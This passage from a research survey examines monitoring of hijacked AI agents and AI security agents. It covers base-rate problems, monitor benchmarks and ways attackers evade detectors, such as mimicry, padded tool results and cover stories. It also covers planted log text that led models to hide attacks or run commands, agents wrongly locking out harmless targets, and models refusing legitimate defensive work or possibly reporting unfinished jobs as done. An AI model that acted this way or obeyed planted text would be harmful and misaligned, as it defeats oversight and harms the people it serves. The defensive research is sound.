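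These results depend heavily on how common hijackings are. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, about two thirds of the same detector's alarms would be real. The true share of hijacked sessions is unknown, and it probably differs a lot between an agent that reads public web pages and one that reads only internal files.

### Anomaly detection since 1987

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published an influential model of anomaly detection in 1987. Her system kept a statistical profile of each user's normal activity and flagged departures from it. Denning assumed that an intruder would use a computer abnormally, and behaviour analytics still relies on that assumption.

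*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made the base-rate problem well known in the field. Axelsson imagined a small office network that produced 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false positive rate of about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 0.1%, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The anomaly detectors with published results had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that looked for the signatures of known attacks came close to the target.

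Axelsson allowed one exception for thieves using stolen accounts, who may leave traces in many events and so give a detector more chances to notice them. Behaviour analytics is therefore better suited to catching a thief who signs in with the bookkeeper's password than to catching a hostile invoice that takes effect in two tool calls.

In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why companies rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite years of promising research. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples, but a detector of new attacks has to recognise things unlike them. Real network traffic also varies so much that unusual but harmless activity is common.

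### False alarms in working security teams

True attacks can be rare among security alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts collected over four years at one security operations centre. Analysts there faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were associated with successful attacks, and another 27% with failed attacks. A further 49% were *benign triggers*, in which a rule correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason. Better rules for spotting suspicious activity would not remove those alerts, because the activity did look suspicious.

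The 99% in the title of Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic's *99% False Positives* (2022) is weaker evidence because the paper is a qualitative study of analysts' views, not a count of alarms.

People also make mistakes when they sort alarms. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six cases from their own systems. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was real 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the true cause. The 83% is a rough figure because the study used so few cases from one centre. But an analyst would need to be far more accurate to handle the alarms in the example above. Wrongly confirming just 1% of the 10,000 false alarms would mean reporting 100 hijackings that never happened, ten times the number of real ones.

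The nearest thing to a field study of agent monitoring comes from Uber. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company ran for more than ten months, eventually on over 7,200 computers and more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. One language model screens each session, and a second investigates anything suspicious by looking up company policies, known attack methods and the source code of the tools involved. Analysts reviewed the resulting alerts and judged 34% to be real problems, 17% to be correct but harmless (mostly Uber's own security testers) and 49% to be false. Many of the false alerts came from complicated sessions, such as analysing a large body of code.

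Half of the system's alerts were correct, which is impressive for a security product but gives little evidence of how well it detects hijacking. The most common real problem was staff exposing passwords or other credentials, which happens far more often than an attack. Li, Hu and colleagues describe most other kinds of incident as exceedingly rare. They don't report how many attacks the system missed in use, or what share of harmless sessions it flagged.

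Uber also built a simple filter that blocks prompts containing credentials, which it recognises by their format and apparent randomness. Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, it correctly identified 206 credentials and wrongly flagged six other strings. If each wrongly flagged string appeared in only one session, the false positive rate was about 0.003% of sessions or lower, close to the target in the example. Fraudulent payments would be harder to detect this way because they look much like any other payment.

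Field results that report both missed hijackings and false alarms are hard to find for agent monitors, and even harder to find for behaviour analytics that learns an agent's baseline. *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, written by Sharad for the security company Splunk, argues that existing behaviour analytics already does most of what agents require, but it gives no error rates. Readers who want those rates have to rely mainly on benchmarks.

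### Both error rates on benchmarks

The best independent test is *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) by Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, who had no detector of their own to promote. They first reviewed how other researchers had tested 11 detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the researchers had varied that share to see how the detectors performed when attacks were rare.

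They then tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta's LlamaFirewall security software, on recorded AgentDojo runs and a set of simulated runs called *AgentDrift* (2026). For each new step, a language model looks at the original request and the earlier steps, and decides whether the agent has started working towards something the user didn't ask for. Like auto mode's classifier, it doesn't receive the tools' results.

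Uber's team compared ADR with three other monitors on AgentDojo and on its own benchmark, ADR-Bench, which has 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks. GuardAgent checks an agent's behaviour against written policies, and ALRPHFS compares it with known attack patterns. The version of LlamaFirewall tested used a text classifier and fixed rules. The table shows the share of attacks each monitor detected, followed by the share of harmless runs it flagged.

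| Monitor | Tested by | ADR-Bench or *AgentDrift* | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | Uber | 66.7%, 0% | 100%, 5.5% |
| ALRPHFS | Uber | 40.5%, 13.1% | 84.2%, 5.5% |
| GuardAgent | Uber | 21.4%, 11.5% | 71.1%, 14.5% |
| LlamaFirewall | Uber | 19.0%, 15.4% | 97.4%, 38.2% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | Abbasi and colleagues | 84.7%, 22.1% | 90.0%, 17.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Abbasi and colleagues | 87.4%, 31.3% | 88.3%, 3.8% |

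Apart from ADR's zero, the lowest false positive rate is 3.8%. At that rate, a million sessions would produce about 38,000 false alarms, or more than 4,000 for each hijacking detected. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, about a third of the alarms would be real, which many security teams could accept. But the same monitor flagged 31.3% of harmless runs on *AgentDrift*, so a company can't assume the monitor would achieve a 3.8% rate on its own agents.

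ADR raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, but its false positive rate could still be just over 1%, the rate that caused 10,000 false alarms in the example. To show that the rate is below 0.001%, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless sessions without an alarm. No benchmark of agent attacks mentioned so far is close to that size. Uber also designed both the monitor and the benchmark. ADR missed a third of the attacks. When the team removed the first round of screening, the detection rate rose to 80.5%, but the monitor raised two false alarms.

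A detector can do well on a popular summary measure and still raise too many false alarms. The measure is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless run. For one of the simple detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained, that chance was 87.9%, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, the detector would raise 12 false alarms for every correct one.

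### Why simulated data flatters detectors

Companies rarely publish records of real attacks by their staff or on their agents, so researchers often simulate them. Research on insider threats has long relied on artificial office logs with made-up activity by malicious employees added. A detector can do well on such data by learning how the designers imagined an attack, or by learning patterns they accidentally introduced when generating the data.

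*AgentDrift* shows how this can happen. A language model wrote its 12,536 runs, which cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work. To check that the benchmark was not too easy, the paper tested a crude detector trained on six simple features, such as the number of steps and suspicious keywords. The detector caught only 55.4% of attacks, which seemed to show that finding the rest would require understanding the runs.

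Abbasi and colleagues then tried a classifier that only counts words and pairs of words. It caught 76.3% of attacks without flagging any of 825 harmless runs. The word "2026" alone was a strong clue, because it appeared in 74.2% of ordinary harmless training runs but only 4.6% of the attacks. Removing all the digits made almost no difference, because many other words also distinguished attacks from harmless runs. AgentDojo has a similar weakness, with five fixed phrases appearing in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless runs.

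None of the detectors trained on *AgentDrift* did better than chance on AgentDojo, even though similar detectors trained on AgentDojo itself did well there. AlignmentCheck worked on both, perhaps because it judges whether an action fits the request and was not trained on either benchmark. Meta had evaluated it on AgentDojo, though, so that result may somewhat overstate its performance. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites another example, in which researchers developed a detector with 35,000 synthetic records and reported that it wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

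This is an old problem. In a large American test of intrusion detectors in the late 1990s, detection rates fell sharply on new kinds of attack, but false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but kept the simulated background traffic much the same. Harmless activity in a real company keeps changing, and a test with unchanging background traffic doesn't show how a detector handles those changes.

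### Harmful actions that look like ordinary work

Even with perfect data, behaviour monitoring cannot distinguish an attack from a normal task if both produce the same behaviour. Suppose the company lets the accounts assistant update bank details because suppliers sometimes change banks. When a supplier really has changed banks, the assistant opens the invoice, edits the supplier's record and pays the new account. It takes the same steps when it obeys a hostile invoice, so a detector that looks only at tool calls will flag both cases or neither.

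In the earlier example with 10,000 invoices, 200 payments went to new or changed accounts, and ten of those were fraudulent. If a detector flagged all 200, only 5% of its alerts would be correct. More training on tool calls would not improve that, because the log doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the fraudulent payments from the legitimate ones. Somebody has to phone the supplier to check that the account is genuine.

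*AgentDrift* includes harmless runs that resemble attacks, which were much harder for the detectors. The simple detector that raised 12 false alarms for each real one flagged 38.7% of these attack-like runs, compared with 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs. At a 2% attack rate, 3.9% of its alarms would be real if every harmless run resembled an attack, and 11.7% if none did. A false positive rate therefore means little unless the testers also describe the harmless work they used.

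*DriftNet* (2026), a detector from the team behind *AgentDrift*, raised 14 false alarms in one test. Several came from routine coding work that an intruder might also do, such as installing security patches, cleaning up files and reading logs. Others came from agents that opened unfamiliar websites for good reasons. In 12 of the 14 cases, *DriftNet* put the probability of an attack above 99%, so raising the alarm threshold would not have removed those errors without losing many real detections.

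Monitors can also miss attacks. ADR caught every attack on ADR-Bench that tried to bypass security controls, but only one of five that abused permissions the agent already had.

An attacker can also imitate normal behaviour. Security researchers have studied these *mimicry attacks* since the early 2000s. Someone who knows that the accounts assistant pays invoices at the end of the month can send a false one then, for an ordinary amount. A more patient attacker might introduce small changes until the baseline includes them, a danger Axelsson also recognised.

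How easily an attacker can evade a detector depends on what the detector measures. Three of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained relied partly on the length of the tools' results, which an attacker can influence. When the researchers lengthened the hostile results, the detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the simple detector and from 68.2% to zero for a small neural network that reads the order of tool calls. A third, which analyses the text of each step, still caught 53.1%. The researchers changed only the records and didn't check whether the longer attacks would still have fooled an agent.

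Apart from that experiment, they did not test attackers who adapt, and only one of the 11 earlier evaluations they examined had done so. Adaptive attackers have already beaten MELON and most text filters, so error rates against a determined attacker are probably higher than those in the table.

### When the baseline changes

Monitoring software can mistake an updated agent for a hijacked one, because both depart from their usual behaviour. Suppose the company moves the accounts assistant to a new model, which looks up each supplier twice before paying. Every session now differs from the baseline. If the software needs 14 days to learn a new baseline, as Exabeam's does for most of its baselines, the security team must either tolerate two weeks of false alarms or silence them and risk missing an attack.

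The effect of new tools is easier to measure. Abbasi and colleagues made familiar tools look new by hiding their names from the detectors. When they hid every name, the false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7% for the neural network that reads the order of calls, and from 19.2% to 65.7% for the simple detector. The neural network was better than the simple detector at ranking attacks above harmless runs when all the names were visible, but it lost that advantage once about half of the tool calls used unfamiliar names.

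Hiding some tool names during training as well partly solved the problem. The neural network's false positive rate then stayed between about 5% and 7%, no matter how many tools were new. That is a large improvement, but a 5% rate would still mean 50,000 false alarms in a million sessions.

A company could instead reset the alarm threshold after each change, so that the detector raises about as many alarms as before. The researchers tried this with 200 unlabelled runs from a new kind of work. The simple detector still flagged 22% to 31% of harmless runs on average. The neural network caught only 12% to 27% of attacks when 2% of the runs were hijacked. A new threshold can limit the number of alarms but can't restore a detector's ability to tell attacks from normal work.

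New tasks caused much less trouble, with no clear change in how well the detectors ranked attacks when the agents did unfamiliar tasks with familiar tools. Companies often change an agent's model or prompt, but the researchers did not measure the effect of those changes separately. For the accounts assistant, the safest course would be to rerun a set of known invoices after each update and compare the new behaviour with the old before trusting the alarms again.

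### Making false alarms rarer or cheaper

Supporters of monitoring reply that an agent with a narrow job behaves more regularly than a person, so departures from its routine should be easier to spot. TraceAegis offers some indirect evidence for this, with a false positive rate of about 6% on agents with fixed workflows and about a third on AgentDojo's varied tasks. The tests differed in other ways too, and neither compared agents with people. Sharad warns that existing baselines may not suit agents, because judging them by human standards could cause many false alarms, while treating them as ordinary automated software could hide real anomalies.

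Even if narrow work explains the whole difference, it reduced false alarms only about sixfold, while the example needs a thousandfold reduction. Regular behaviour helps more with the workload of checking alarms. If the accounts assistant runs one session a day, a 1% false positive rate means three or four false alarms a year. The bookkeeper could easily check every alarm, although nearly all would still be false.

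Combining several weak signals could in theory help much more. Suppose two warning signs each appear in 95% of hijacked sessions and 1% of harmless ones. If they are independent, both will appear in about nine of the ten hijacked sessions and only 100 of the million harmless ones. Requiring a third sign of the same quality would leave eight or nine real alarms and about one false alarm.

Real warning signs are seldom independent. Editing a supplier's record and paying an unfamiliar account are both unusual for the accounts assistant, but both happen when a supplier genuinely changes banks. If half of the harmless sessions with one sign also have the other, the pair appears in 5,000 harmless sessions, instead of the 100 expected if the signs were independent. A risk score that adds up how unusual each action is will then greatly overstate the danger. Better signals would come from different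 sources, such as the bank's check on the account holder's name.

Measured gains from combining signals have been modest so far. Abbasi and colleagues compared a detector that used only general features of behaviour, such as the number of steps, with the simple detector, which also used information about the tools involved. Adding the tool information cut the false positive rate from 28.4% to 19.2%, but the detection rate also fell, from 79.5% to 77.1%. With unfamiliar tools, the simple detector did worse than the one based on behaviour alone. Context from outside the log may help more. When Li, Hu and colleagues stopped ADR from inspecting tools' source code, it caught 57.1% of attacks instead of 66.7%, and its published scores imply that about one in six of its alarms was then false.

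False alarms also matter less if each one causes only a short delay. At the earlier costs of $5 per check and $5,000 per fraud, checking the alarms from the detector with a 1% false positive rate would cost about $50,000. The detector could prevent about $47,500 in losses if each of the ten hijackings led to one fraud. The company would roughly break even, although more than 99.9% of the alarms would be false.

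With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the checks would cost only about $5,000. They would be worthwhile even if the bookkeeper refused just 17% of the fraudulent payments, the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused early in a session. A monitor that triggers a cheap check can therefore be useful even when far fewer than half of its alarms are real.

This reply has the best experimental support. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent under attack completed far more work when AgentSentry removed the suspicious text and let the agent continue than when every alarm stopped it. There is less evidence from security teams. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025) recommends graduated responses to ambiguous behaviour, such as an extra identity check or a temporary cut in access, but it is a conceptual paper without measurements. Moosmann and colleagues mention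 a 2019 study that argued false positives had no significant effect on the security operations centres it covered.

The $5 estimate leaves out how people respond to recurring false alarms. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), security teams often narrow the rule responsible by adding exclusions, which accumulate and persist. A company tired of alarms about new bank details might exempt its accounts assistant from the rule, but then changes requested by an attacker wouldn't trigger the rule either.

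## Whether automated response reduces harm or gives attackers a new target

Few companies have enough analysts to check thousands of alarms a day. Some companies are turning to *security agents*, AI agents that investigate alarms and may also act on them, for instance by locking an account. Supporters expect these agents to stop attacks sooner, while critics worry that attackers will manipulate them through the logs, emails and files the agents read.

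### A randomised trial

Microsoft sells an agent that sorts emails reported by employees as possible phishing. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes the company's test of it with 167 professional security analysts, split at random into three groups. One group worked without the agent. Another saw its verdicts and reasons, with the emails it judged malicious at the top of the queue. The third had the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent had chosen it. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the better analysts got the agent, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison between companies.

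Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent closes every email it judges harmless, as the product normally does, so analysts read only the rest. It also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the sample. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, analysts would still find 3.1 times as many per minute. In both cases, 83% of the gain came from having fewer harmless emails to read.

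The effect on protection is less clear. The share of malicious emails caught rose from 79% without the agent to 88% with a faultless agent, but it was 70% with an agent that missed a fifth of them. The difference between 79% and 70% could be due to chance, but the trial can't rule out that a less accurate agent lets more attacks through.

Bono also gave some emails false verdicts with plausible reasons. The table shows how often analysts' verdicts matched the agent's. Analysts in the group without the agent never saw its verdicts.

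| Agent's verdict | Analysts with the agent | Analysts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly | 46% | 17% |

Analysts mostly made their own judgment when the agent called an email malicious, but they tended to accept its verdict when it called one harmless. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, they missed it nearly three times as often as analysts working alone. In normal use they would miss all such emails, because the product closes the ones the agent clears. An attacker therefore has most to gain from making the agent call an attack harmless, which nobody in the trial tried to do. The trial measured how fast analysts found attacks but did not measure whether the company suffered less damage.

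### Benchmarks of AI investigators

*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent on 475 real threats and 319 false alarms. The agent caught 97.1% of the threats and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. The paper reports that human analysts typically catch 85–90% and reject 70–80%, but those figures come from operational data, not from analysts working on the same cases. Real threats also made up 60% of the test, far more than in practice. Yang and colleagues studied a security operations centre that handled at least 24,000 alerts a day. At that volume, the same error rate on false alarms would leave analysts with more than 6,000 harmless alerts daily.

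Other agents have done much worse. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario and let them search the surrounding logs. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, when they may have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own work made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

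The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, nearly all of them correctly.

The benchmark may make this result look more impressive than it is. Two detection rules, both for web server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Passing on only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The test provides little evidence about subtler attacks.

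Unlike the two benchmarks, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* let the agent contain attacks, in a simulated company. Automatic containment stopped 17 attacks, typically within 8.9 minutes, while people who reviewed every alert stopped 32, typically within 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment needed 6 human reviews a day instead of 76.

Whether the software does less harm than human review depends on what happens to the 15 attacks it didn't stop. If every attack took the typical time to stop, human reviewers would allow about 918 minutes of attack in total (32 × 28.7). The software would allow about 151 minutes for the attacks it stopped, so the two totals would be equal if the other 15 ran for about 51 minutes each. If they ran longer on average, automation would increase the total. Analysts could review everything the software left alone, but that would take up much of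 the time it saved them.

### Lower breach costs at automated companies

An earlier Microsoft study, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), used data from live operations. Bono describes its results as improvements "associated" with AI, a weaker claim than the trial supports. Breach-cost surveys also show only associations. IBM's annual data breach report has found lower average costs at companies that use AI and automation heavily in security, but these companies may differ from the rest in other ways.

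Suppose a breach costs $3 million at companies with large security budgets, which have better backups and more staff, and $5 million at other companies. Automation doesn't change the cost in either group, but 80% of the well-funded companies use it and only 20% of the others do. If the two groups are the same size, breaches will cost an average of $3.4 million at companies with automation and $4.6 million at those without, a $1.2 million difference that automation did not cause.

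The survey could also understate the benefit, because it covers only companies that had a breach. If automation prevents many small breaches, the survey misses those savings, and the breaches that remain may be unusually expensive. Researchers would need to compare similar companies before and after they adopted automation, or introduce it in randomly chosen departments first, to separate these effects.

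### Planted text in security data

Attackers can often get text into a company's logs without breaking in. A server may record the username someone typed or the web address they asked for, even if it rejects the request. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) mentions a malware sample found in real use that contained text aimed at AI-assisted security analysis.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) planted text in artificial logs of attacks and asked GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked when the model was classifying entries. False claims of authority made it call 68% of the malicious entries harmless. Summaries were the most vulnerable. Text that imitated the log's own structure corrupted 96% of them, usually by making the model omit the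 attack or play it down.

Planted text can also make an agent act. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models that investigated faults in cloud systems and could propose commands, which the test software intercepted. The models tried to run the planted command in between 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) of trials. Recognising an attack did not always keep a model from doing something dangerous. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the planted text in 80% of trials but still tried to run some dangerous command in 15.6%. None of the commercial or open-source filters that scanned the logs caught more than one of the 32 attacks.

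A defence works better if the model's output can't override fixed rules. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that protects groups of agents. A language model labels sensitive data and risky actions, and ordinary software keeps the labels attached as agents pass work to each other. The system holds irreversible actions, such as sending data outside, until it has checked the whole chain of events against its rules. Across four benchmarks, it reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, but wrongly blocked 4.6% to 7.2% of harmless tasks.

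Dai and colleagues then planted text aimed at the defending model itself. Attack success rose only slightly, to between 14.1% and 15.4%, with false claims of authorisation working best. The rules probably limited the damage, because nothing the model writes can remove a warning label. But the test used three fixed kinds of attack, and no attacker revised them after failures. In a separate test, attackers who disguised their actions or split them up succeeded 22.7% of the time. These attacks may have been stronger in general, since they also succeeded more often against the unprotected system.

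*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* did let an attacker adapt. The attacker wrote cover stories into fields it controlled, such as the stated reason for a change, and learned only whether the model dismissed the alert. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly dismissed 56% of the attacks within eight tries, not counting those it had already dismissed without a cover story. Gemini 4 dismissed 17% within four tries. The successful cover stories contained plausible excuses rather than instructions, so a filter that looks for commands would probably miss them, much as AgentSentry missed false statements presented as facts.

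### Wrongful containment

A security agent can also do damage by locking out the wrong person or disconnecting the wrong machine. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models from late 2025 on 40 simulated attacks each. Each model had up to 15 steps per attack to search logs, read emails, isolate computers, block websites or reset accounts. The table shows how often each model contained anything, how often it contained something it shouldn't have, and when it first acted.

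| Model | Any containment | Wrongful containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75.0% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 10.6 |

In Barnes's results, the models correctly identified the real threat whenever they acted, but often contained harmless targets as well. Sonnet 4.5 looks the most careful, mainly because it acted least often. When it contained something, it made at least one mistake in 72% of cases, compared with 70% to 83% for the other models. Newer models may do better.

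Every episode contained a real attack, so the test could not measure how often an agent would disrupt a company on an ordinary day. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* simulated a company with dozens of attacks a day among 200 people, and 2 of the 16 automatic actions each day hit harmless activity. If a real company had one attack a month and the same number of daily mistakes, it would wrongly contain harmless activity about 60 times for every attack.

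An attacker might cause such disruption on purpose. Account lockouts already have this weakness. If a system locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock out its owner. Similarly, someone who wanted the company to miss its payments could send the accounts assistant an invoice containing an obviously hostile instruction. Even if the assistant ignored the instruction, the security agent could detect it and shut the assistant down.

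The damage comes from the response to a correct alarm, so a better detector would not solve this problem. If stopping the assistant costs $1,000 each time, as in the earlier example, 20 such invoices would cost $20,000. Holding the related payments for a $5 check each would cost $100.

Barnes's test with planted text comes closest to measuring this threat. The most effective planted text, which fitted the context of the investigation, influenced the agent's actions in 15% to 25% of cases. Barnes counted any action that used a detail found only in the planted text, such as a computer's name. This count includes searches as well as lockouts, so the results don't show how often an attacker could choose who gets locked out.

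A security agent can also fail by refusing to act. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 34.3% of legitimate requests to analyse malware and 43.8% of requests to strengthen a system's defences. A person can rephrase a refused request, but the paper warns that an autonomous agent might leave the system exposed and report the job as finished. The study tested people's requests, so it is unknown how often an agent would do this.

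### Doubts among bank security teams

For *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026), Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric interviewed six practitioners from banks and consultancies in early 2025 and surveyed 14, mostly in finance. The leader of one bank's cyber defence team said they would not rely on AI for high-stakes monitoring without clear safeguards against manipulation of the model or its data. Others said that analysts stop paying attention to alerts they can't explain, and that auditors won't accept a decision nobody can justify.

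Ten of the 14 survey respondents expected AI tools to dominate financial cybersecurity within five years, but half called trust in AI recommendations a major challenge. Four or five (the paper gives both figures) had already encountered attacks on AI systems. The sample is too small to represent the industry. Models have improved since the survey, but better accuracy alone would not satisfy the auditors.

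Karaosman and colleagues recommend that companies say explicitly where AI may influence security work and where it may not. For example, they would not let AI block anything without human approval. A strict ban on such blocking would remove the speed that makes automated response attractive.

### Making a security agent safer

One proposal is to pass the model structured fields instead of raw text. Pandey and Bhujang tested a weaker version, marking each field and telling the model that its contents were untrusted. This reduced the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. When they also limited the model to a few fixed answers, the rate fell to 11.8%, but false claims of authority still made the model call 33% of malicious entries harmless.

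An attacker can still put a message in a username, even if the username is marked as a separate field. Times, amounts and the company's own records are safer because attackers have less freedom over what they contain. Auto mode does something similar by hiding tool results from its classifier. None of the tests of planted text in logs removed all of the attacker's free text, so they don't show how much protection removing it would give or how many attacks the agent would miss without that evidence.

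Another proposal is to prefer actions that people can undo. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent that can take only reversible actions on its own, such as ending a login session. It must write a script for undoing each action and test the action on a simulated copy of the network first. The test might reveal, for example, that the action would disconnect a server everyone depends on. This is a proposed design, and no published evidence shows that its safeguards reduce wrongful containment. Reversible actions can still cause harm, because a supplier may miss a payment deadline before a disconnected payment system is restored.

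The evidence for limiting the agent's authority is better. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models that managed computer networks and read tickets, alerts and logs containing planted text. Without protection, 82.5% of attacks led to an unsafe action. Blocking all configuration changes cut this to 5% but also stopped every legitimate change. A check against the company's approval records stopped all 240 attacks and let every approved change through.

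That result is partly due to how the test defined unsafe changes, which included any configuration change made without approval. The result also depends on attackers being unable to alter the approval records. Security teams often can't wait for approval during an attack, so a company would have to approve certain responses in advance, such as holding any payment to a bank account added that day.

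A company can also limit which alerts the agent may dismiss. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, models with full authority to dismiss alerts removed about 90% of false alarms from the analysts' queue, but also 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. In a redesigned system, the riskiest alerts went straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could dismiss others only when it was highly confident. It removed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict in the first three simulations, but removed 4 of 23 in three new ones. An adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed with all of them, though seven is too few to show that the system is safe.

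Instructions are a weaker limit than access controls. When Shah told the models only to report problems, not fix them, most almost never ran the planted commands, but Llama 3.3 ran them in 30% of trials. Shah recommends giving such agents read-only tools, which would prevent them from making changes no matter what they read, but did not test this.

A company can give an agent more autonomy as the agent builds a good record. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) proposes starting the agent on past incidents, then running it alongside analysts, and only later allowing limited use in production. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a fourteen-month study in a university's security operations centre, where analysts used an AI companion on live cases. Neither paper tested whether a good record at one stage predicts safe behaviour with more authority at the next.

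A convincing record also takes time to build, because even after 300 correct containments in a row, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%. The record may not apply to new attacks either. The redesigned system with Gemini 4 detected 88% of attacks of the kinds its rules were tuned on, but only 17% of those it had not been prepared for. A company should therefore test a security agent on unfamiliar attacks, including attempts to provoke a lockout, before giving it more authority.

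## What attacks outside the laboratory show

Benchmarks and competitions test how agents handle deliberate attacks, but they don't show how often criminals attack agents or how much damage they do. News reports on those questions often mix three kinds of evidence. A researcher's demonstration on a real product proves that an attack is possible, hostile text on a live web page proves that somebody tried one, and only a victim's loss proves that an attack did harm.

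### Hostile text on live web pages

In early 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases of web pages with text aimed at AI systems. One page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to make AI ad reviewers approve it. Other pages contained instructions for an agent to delete a database, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to the attacker's payment account.

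Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using indirect injection, but its evidence is of attempted attacks. It knows of no confirmed case in which injected text fooled an ad reviewer in real use. Because it had little information about which attacks worked, it rated their severity by the instructions in the text. A page with instructions to destroy data therefore counts as "critical" even if no agent obeys them. One page rated critical seems to belong to someone trying to scare off programs that copy the page's content.

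Of the attempts Unit 42 detected, 28.6% were meant only to produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe in the middle of a summary. Another 14.2% were meant to destroy data, 9.5% to get harmful content past AI moderators and 6.2% to trigger unauthorised transactions. Unit 42 does not report how many attempts it detected, so the 6.2% could be a handful of pages or thousands.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google searched for indirect prompt injections in a collection of 2–3 billion crawled pages a month, including blogs and forums but not social media. According to daily.dev's summary, most of what Google found was harmless pranks, attempts to influence search results and basic experiments. Malicious detections still grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is a better guide to the trend than a count from one vendor's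 customers, because a crawl of the public web doesn't depend on who buys a security product. But it leaves out private email and documents, where a hostile invoice would reach an accounts assistant.

Deciding what to count is also difficult. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that site owners and contributors, as well as adversaries, can embed instructions in a page. Unit 42 opens its own article by asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them, so a program that counted every page with instructions for AI would include that article.

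Some attackers target security software instead. The security company Check Point reports phishing emails with invisible text meant to get them past AI filters. It also found the first known malware containing text designed to make AI tools classify it as harmless. That attempt failed, according to BusinessGhana's *AI Evasion The Next Frontier of Malware Techniques*.

### What a vendor's count can show

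Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, published in July 2026, reports that detections of "longer malicious payloads" rose roughly fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. Check Point Research interprets this as a sign of more indirect injection, because long payloads are more typical of attacks that arrive through documents and web pages. That is a reasonable guess, but the length of a text doesn't show where it came from. Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, a promotional page, states without qualification that indirect injections themselves rose fivefold.

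A vendor's count of attacks is the number of times its detectors raised an alarm among its customers. It can show which techniques are in circulation and give early warning of a change, but it doesn't measure how many attacks worked or how many attackers there were, since one person can send the same text to thousands of companies. The count can also rise because the vendor gained customers or changed its detectors, or because companies began testing their own agents.

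False alarms alone could produce a rise like the one Check Point reported. Suppose a detector flags 5% of harmless long prompts and no harmless short ones. If long prompts grow from 4% to 20% of the total as customers move from chatbots to agents that read whole documents, the share of prompts flagged rises from 0.2% to 1% without any attacks. There is no evidence that false alarms explain all of Check Point's rise, but ruling that out would require the detector's false positive rate and the number of long prompts each month.

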